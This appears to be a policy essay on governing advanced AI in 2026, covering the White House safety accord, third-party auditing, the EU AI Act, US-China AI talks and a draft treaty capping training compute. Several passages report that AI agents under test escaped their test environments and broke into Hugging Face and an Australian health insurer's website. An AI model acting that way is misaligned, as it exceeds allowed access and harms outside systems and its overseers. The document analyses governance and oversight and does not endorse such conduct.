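On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted about 20 technology executives and investors for lunch at the White House, and he and six of them signed a page of safety promises. Trump called the document "morally binding" and "almost like a Constitution", as Singh reported in *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document* (2026). The document sets no penalty for a breach. Eight weeks earlier, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had gained the power under the AI Act to fine AI developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. The Act binds any company that offers its models in Europe.

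### What the six companies signed

The document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers that term, and The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order the same day that replaces "artificial intelligence" with it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name the signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. All six made the same promises, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as four layers of control:

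1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

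The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, they must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." This requirement clearly stems from disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into the website of Australia's public health insurer. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that OpenAI learned of the Australian break-in in August, told the government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and then left the case off a list of incidents it published.

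None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. A company could therefore comply fully without changing much.

### Who audits, and who hears the result

Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the audit. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For other factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and their factories cut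 pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether a model is safe, so an AI auditor who wanted to please a company could more easily overstate its model's safety.

Zuckerberg told reporters that the auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who would receive a bad report about his decisions. OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, is a stronger check than anything in the accord. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be.

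Trump said at the time that he might appoint about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise." Five days later he instead announced a task force of officials called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who had spent the year fighting Anthropic for the Pentagon.

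The task force has made the accord somewhat firmer by telling the companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The auditor deadline is useful because from 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is.

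*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning one since July, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers. That body can fine or expel its members, and most brokers cannot legally trade with the public unless they belong. An AI regulator that developers could leave freely would have much less power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can be effective but that the government has to take part.

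### Earlier pledges and how companies kept them

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden. They promised, among other things, to have their own staff and outsiders look for flaws in their models before release, to protect the files that contain a trained model (its weights) from theft, and to publish what each model could and couldn't do. Nine more companies joined by the following summer. The commitments were to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

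Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. These grades measure openness as much as conduct, since a company might guard its weights well but have good reasons not to describe how. Still, a promise does little to reassure rivals if outsiders cannot see whether it is being kept.

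The pledge that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 was more demanding. Sixteen companies, and later 20, agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Each was to publish its policy before a summit in Paris in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies in 2025. Musk's xAI had a draft ready for Paris, said it would finish a revised version within three months, and missed that deadline. The companies set their own thresholds and decided for themselves whether a model had crossed one.

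Deadlines seem to have helped. Several companies published their policies in the weeks before the Paris summit, when not having one would have been embarrassing. Companies were less reliable about keeping promises that had no date. Google, for example, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety document for it until about three weeks later, after critics had complained, and that first version was rather thin.

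### When a promise without a penalty works

In the first version of the two developers' game, each company will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. A public pledge to hold back might therefore be sufficient, because it makes their intentions common knowledge.

The game theorist Robert Aumann identified a problem with this kind of pledge in 1990. A company that plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races too, so it too wants its rival to believe the pledge. Since a company would sign whether or not it planned to race, its signature shouldn't persuade anyone. But people turn out to be more trusting. Russell Cooper and colleagues reported in 1992 that players in a game of this type almost never reached the better outcome without communication, but nearly always did when both could announce their plans first.

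In the prisoner's dilemma version, a breach must also be penalised, and whoever penalises it, whether a government or customers and investors, must be able to recognise it. The companies have not agreed on what counts as dangerous, so they are in the same position as the Magdeburg students who did not know the threshold and mostly broke their pledges. Everyone will know, however, whether a company hired an auditor.

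Two older industries show how much enforcement matters. After a disastrous chemical leak in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside checks and no way to punish members. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members cut their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Nuclear power companies set up a stricter body after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors grade each plant, and the chief executives learn the grades in front of one another. Joseph Rees, who studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought it had greatly improved safety. Each company knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, and a federal regulator that could close plants backed up the inspectors. After a year of break-ins, AI companies may also fear that one company's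 failure could hurt them all, but so far they have had no such regulator behind their commitments.

A company can also sign a pledge to make a law less likely to pass. In a hypothetical example, a law would cost a company 10 and has a 60 percent chance of passing, for an expected cost of 6. If a pledge costs 1 and lowers that chance to 40 percent, the company's total expected cost falls to 5, so it gains even if the pledge makes nobody safer.

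The accord shows signs of this. On the morning he signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology, and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. The text leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" later. The signers disagree about what they have done. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Amodei had taken suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader the day before the lunch, so Anthropic at least was not offering the pledge as a substitute for a law.

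Pledges can also make laws easier to pass. In 2025 California required large frontier developers to publish safety policies much like the ones they had promised in Seoul, and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators found it easier to demand something that the leading companies had already said they could do. A public promise may also have some legal force without a new statute. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has used that power against Facebook and others for breaking promises about privacy. Ferguson could already use it against a company that advertised its commitment to the accord and then ignored it.

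### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

A stronger pledge might break the law. On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the lunch, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

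American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who sue must show that there was an agreement, and if they win, they can collect three times their losses. Companies that independently reach the same view have not made an agreement, and the law also protects people who ask the government for rules, even rules that would benefit them. If the subscribers' only evidence is public speeches, their case looks weak.

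A signed promise to stop training larger models would carry much more risk under antitrust law, and good intentions might not be a defence. In the 1970s an association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a court could not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Officials also have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to keep any of them from introducing the controls early. The carmakers settled without admitting it.

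Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies can discuss safety. Sam Altman says safety work needn't wait for one. Both could be right, because sharing test methods or incident reports is already fairly safe legally, while agreeing to delay a product is not. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

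Guidance would not have prevented the September suit, since a regulator's assurance that it won't sue does not bind private customers. An exemption limited to agreements that a public agency has read and approved would protect the companies better and make it harder for them to hide a cartel behind a safety programme, as the carmakers allegedly did. The Defense Production Act sets a precedent by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has supervised. Without similar protection, rivals can safely agree to hire auditors but cannot safely agree to pause, as the two developers need to do. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by ordering all the companies to slow down.

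### What European law requires

The AI Act covers many uses of AI, from hiring to policing, but its rules for general-purpose models matter most here. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must document how it works, give the businesses that build on it the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release their models openly are exempt from some of these duties. The law presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is arbitrary, but a company can work out in advance whether a model will cross it.

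These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Experts drew up a code of practice that companies could sign as a simple way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the part on safety, and Meta refused. The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, whereas OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia.

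Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google's parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would be about $10.5 billion.

A fine deters companies only to the extent that they expect to pay it. In the two developers' game, if a lone racer is certain to be fined 3, restraint is worthwhile for a company that thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back. If the regulator catches and fines only half of lone racers, the expected fine falls to 1.5, and the company must be more than 80 percent confident. If the regulator catches only a third, the expected fine is 1, which is too small to make restraint worthwhile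 however confident the company is.

### The first cases and the research exemption

The Commission may soon show how likely a fine is. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). A formal investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

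Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover these tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the companies could argue that this includes running an agent in a cybersecurity test.

The Commission could respond that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and that breaking into Hugging Face's computers falls under that phrase. However, the Act defines the phrase as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory, which does not describe an escape well. A stronger argument is that the exemption ends when the company releases the model. The developer must then have assessed the model's risks, and a break-in during testing is strong evidence about them. If an agent ran on a model that was already for sale, the exemption may not help the developer.

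If the exemption covers escapes, the law is weakest at the stage when developers know least about what a model will do. The biologists at Asilomar worried most about this stage and based their rules on keeping organisms inside the laboratory. If the exemption doesn't cover escapes, companies may move risky tests outside Europe or run fewer of them, and fewer tests would leave everyone knowing less about the models. A rule that did not restrict the experiments themselves but required developers to contain them and report any escape would avoid most of both problems.

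### On whose authority

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed to it | The companies, at President Biden's request | The companies, at the request of Britain and South Korea | Six companies and President Trump | The European Parliament and the EU's member governments |
| Who checks | The companies and testers they invite | Mostly the companies | An auditor that each company hires | The European Commission |
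| Who gets the results | The public, in part | The public, in part | The company's board | The Commission |
| Penalty | None stated | None stated | None stated | Fines and limits on sale |

The accord depends on the consent of the people it constrains. That makes it quick to write and hard for them to call unfair, but the people a dangerous model would harm did not consent. Trump, an elected official, also signed it, but his signature does not make it law, and his successor could drop it without anyone's approval. Private reports to company boards are also less open than Buchanan and Keohane require.

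The AI Act has a better claim to legitimacy than the White House pledge. The European Parliament passed it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, member governments approved it two months later, and companies can challenge the Commission's fines in court. But the process was slow. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before most people had heard of large language models, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before it passed. Even binding dates can change, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Few voters could say who in Brussels decides whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

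Görgen complains that the companies and Washington settled who would have authority over AI without involving governments in the global South. Those governments had no vote on the AI Act either. But the Act does apply to Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, whereas no Chinese company signed the accord in Washington.

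## Attempts at international control of advanced AI

European regulators cannot fine a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe, and a pause in one country gives developers elsewhere time to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries stopped. Scher's team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking.

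### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024 but reached no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites this agreement, which both governments recorded in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement required little of either government, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine launch missiles. Outsiders also cannot verify compliance, because they cannot see whether an officer weighs a computer's advice or merely approves it.

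The two governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington that September, they set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

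*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use Trump's new name for the technology. The disagreement is harmless, but it shows how easily two governments can leave the same meeting with different ideas of what they agreed to.

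| Meeting | Written down | Announced by American officials |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons (both governments) | Nothing further |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents (both governments) | A shared name for the technology |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xi's call to keep AI under human control (China's account) | Guardrails on AI, and human involvement in military decisions made with it |

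The incident channel could be useful. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warn that a government could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Australia's health insurance website had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Beijing might have suspected the American military, and a quick call could have eased that suspicion. But OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia, and Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that a company hasn't reported.

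Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Either side could also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

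### The understanding reached in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, as quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military AI and contains only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

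Bessent seems to have described two different rules. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The American navy's automatic anti-missile guns might break a rule about "any" military decision but not one about major actions. Because there is no text to consult, each government can keep whichever version suits it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

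Unwritten understandings sometimes hold. To help end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey. When the ambassador brought a letter setting out the deal, Kennedy gave it back. The missiles were gone by the following April. In 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave Mikhail Gorbachev a vaguer assurance, that NATO would not move "one inch" to the east. Governments still argue about whether that was a promise and what territory it covered.

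Kennedy had promised a specific act that the Soviet Union could verify. The Shenzhen understanding is closer to Baker's assurance. It may still do some good, because diplomats can start from it when they draft a formal text, and a general on either side who proposes a fully autonomous strike force will have to justify going against his leader's word. But it has no precise terms that an officer could look up or an accuser could cite, and the next president could reasonably say he had never heard of it.

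A written agreement would need people who understand the technology. According to a Reuters report that researchers at Fudan University discussed in May 2026, the trade negotiators on both sides have been coordinating the talks. They meet often, which helps, but they have no special knowledge of weapons or models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar gap in both governments, where authority often lies with people who can't test models, rather than with those best able to.

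### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state. Neither may deal with military uses or give governments orders. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel might help most by producing a shared estimate of where the dangers begin, since uncertainty about a danger threshold caused cooperation to fail in the Magdeburg experiments.

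AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). A panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On the same day, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the departing secretary-general, asked for "responsible pacing" of the technology. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then told the Security Council that they wanted common standards for testing models and fuller disclosure of incidents.

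Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, then agreed to the incident channel with Xi days later. He also resisted curbs on AI during that visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he did so again in November. He seems willing to talk to an equally powerful rival but not to accept rules from a body in which every member votes.

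Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that the United Nations usually cannot override powerful states on technology, and that its search for consensus weakens every text to what the least willing member will accept. The institute also describes US–Chinese talks as at a standstill, but that description predates the September dialogue. It expects lasting rules only after a crisis, and there is some precedent for this, since Washington and Moscow installed their hotline the year after the Cuban crisis. People who fear superintelligence are not much reassured, because they think the first real disaster might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

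### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Governments have not written a treaty to control advanced AI, but several people have tried to draft one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combined principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties with a limit on the computing used to train AI. Scher and colleagues wrote a much more detailed treaty, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. It would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can safely test whether a model could do that, the treaty would instead limit what goes into making one.

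| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it beforehand |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Owning connected AI chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only at a declared and monitored site |

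Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would cap the computing used to train a model at a tenth of the amount at which European law presumes "systemic risk". The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used three times as much as the cap allows. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train more powerful successors. The treaty's technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous.

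### Counting chips and operations

The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by how long they run. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need a week to reach 10²² operations, where oversight begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins. This is why the draft exempts such small groups of chips.

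By the same arithmetic, larger groups would reach the banned level much sooner: 100 chips in about four months, 1,000 in 12 days, and a data centre with 100,000 in less than three hours. Nuclear inspectors hope to detect missing plutonium within a month, which would be far too slow here, so the draft puts inspectors permanently inside the large sites.

Each country would have 120 days to find its chips and move them to declared sites. It would then update a register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. At the sites, cameras and measurements of electricity use would help show what the chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. A simpler precaution is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables hamper training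 but still allow finished models to run.

Hidden chips are the harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a secret data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A cluster small enough to hide could therefore exceed the limit within months. That may be tolerable, because the limit leaves a margin of safety, and a training run a hundred times larger than the limit would take more than three years on 1,000 chips.

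The margin shrinks, however, as researchers find better methods. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without oversight. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but see no way around it. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies, few enough to keep track of. They cite Asilomar as a precedent, though the biologists there were regulating themselves, and most of the research they had paused resumed within months.

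One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors needed to watch only for training. Models now do a growing share of that research at the leading laboratories, so inspectors would also have to check what people use finished models for. Scher and colleagues warned that such checks would be much more invasive.

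### Who inspects and who punishes

An executive council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first and perhaps only members. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that employs the inspectors. The two countries would also keep spying on each other, and the parties would promise not to interfere with satellites and similar means of surveillance.

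If a country suspects a secret site, it can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the council has to approve every such inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. This would revive Baruch's dispute with Gromyko over the veto. The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which it takes a large majority of the council to stop an inspection. Even so, no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

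The penalties would start with closer monitoring, confiscation of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, any party with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize the chips or bomb the site, whether or not the target had signed the treaty. The other parties would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, and the council would review it afterwards. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first hand over or disable its large groups of chips. North Korea kept its nuclear facilities when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and this rule would prevent the equivalent with AI chips if the departing country complied.

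These threats are credible against a small country, but nobody is likely to bomb a data centre in China or the United States, both of which have nuclear weapons. For these two countries, which matter most, the treaty would have to be self-enforcing, as in the first version of the two developers' game. It could be if both governments believed that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it. Scher and colleagues believe this and call the apparent gain from cheating illusory. A leader who thought the winner would rule the world would face a prisoner's dilemma, and nothing in the draft treaty would change his mind.

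### A shared laboratory

The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have given the dangerous nuclear plants to an international owner instead of having inspectors monitor nationally owned ones. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed much the same for AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). A single international organisation would develop advanced AI, and its members would forbid anyone else from developing it.

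A joint project has advantages over an inspectorate. Any large training run outside the project would be a violation whatever its purpose, just as a national enrichment plant would have been under the 1946 plan. Members would share the results, so they would have much less reason to race. Useful research could also continue, whereas Scher's draft would stop most of it.

Countries that share the results of a joint project also share its secrets. In the 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium through a joint company, Urenco. A. Q. Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to build its bomb. CERN, the European physics laboratory that people often suggest as a model, avoids this problem mainly because its discoveries have no obvious military use. CERN also has no power to stop other laboratories from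 doing similar work. A shared AI project would need that power, and therefore an inspectorate.

An inspectorate requires less of rivals than a joint project does, because each only has to stop doing something. But it leaves the chips on national soil, where a government could expel the inspectors and start training immediately. Scher and colleagues suggest possible remedies, such as housing chips in third countries or fitting them with switches that let each side disable the other's. They oppose a joint project for now because nobody, including an international staff, knows how to make superintelligence safe. They do list a closely monitored joint project among the conditions for eventually lifting the ban. Starting with inspections seems sensible, since a joint project that began before the inspectors were in place would be one more competitor.

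### Laboratories, software and uranium

Chatham House says that China cannot accept outside access to model weights, and that the United States has no reason to bind companies it could regulate by itself. Both objections describe current policy fairly, but policies on inspection have changed before. Stalin's government refused to open its territory in 1946, while Gorbachev's agreed in 1987 to let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and check what came out of the gate. Inspectors could do much of the counting in Scher's draft in this way, using electricity use and network traffic, but they could not approve medium-sized training runs without seeing the code and the data.

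Another objection is that software spreads more easily than uranium. Anyone can copy a file, and no treaty can recall a model that its developer has published. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose controlling the hardware instead. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the memory. In that respect, chips may be easier to track than uranium, which many countries can mine.

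That advantage may not last. Washington tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) expect such controls to push Chinese companies to make everything themselves. If they succeed, inspectors would have to monitor a second supply chain, whose builders would have good reason to hide it from Americans.

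Some critics reject the nuclear comparison. They argue that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by two-thirds every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. A country could also renounce the bomb and keep its power stations, but a halt to training would deprive the AI industry of its next products. And governments had seen Hiroshima before they negotiated nuclear controls. Scher and colleagues reply that the precedents show only that governments can accept such measures, not that the measures would work for AI. They argue for acting early because of the size of the risk, and say that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more, so most put it lower. To agree to a halt, political leaders would have to side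 with the worried minority or decide that a smaller risk was also too much.

The nuclear comparison is most useful for counting things and least useful for setting the limit. Inspectors know roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but the 10²⁴ limit is a cautious guess. A government that wanted to raise it could find an expert to argue that it is too cautious.

### Power without a check

If a body tracks researchers and restricts what they publish, a government could use it to silence them for other reasons. Scher and colleagues admit this danger but think the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that doing nothing is neutral, but it is less persuasive to someone who, like Dwarkesh Patel, expects several companies to keep competing.

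The power to attack first and explain later worries me more than the research rules. The American government said it had "credible evidence" about Iraq in 2003, and that evidence was wrong. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto any finding that its own attack was unjustified. Scher and colleagues list the 2025 strikes on Iran among their precedents, but inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium after those strikes. Bombs would destroy chips more reliably than they destroyed the uranium, however. Requiring an independent technical finding before any attack would reduce the risk of abuse, but Scher and colleagues think the delay might be too dangerous.

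### Whose consent

The draft would bind every country that joined, but only the council could amend it. The other members could make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. In return for joining, they would keep access to AI chips, which outsiders would lose. A government that must sign or do without modern computing hasn't consented very freely. Buchanan and Keohane made a similar point about small democracies and the World Trade Organization. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also unequal, but its amendments need the support of a majority of its members.

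Some countries without a leading AI developer have more influence than the draft gives them. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korea makes much of the memory used in AI chips. Taiwan matters most, but China would not let it sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects Taiwan's reactors although Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All three could reasonably demand a say in a treaty that depends on their factories.

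Most countries have no such factories. Many governments in the global South care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it, according to Chatham House. In July 2026, China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from that group. People in these countries would share in any catastrophe, but they would also lose cheaper medicine or teaching if a ban went too far. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants every country to shut unsafe companies out of its market, which a government can do without a treaty. But a country like Malawi would lose far more from this than the company would. A bloc such as the African Union would have more influence, and could ask for seats on the council and a share of the inspectors' jobs in return for its members signing the treaty.
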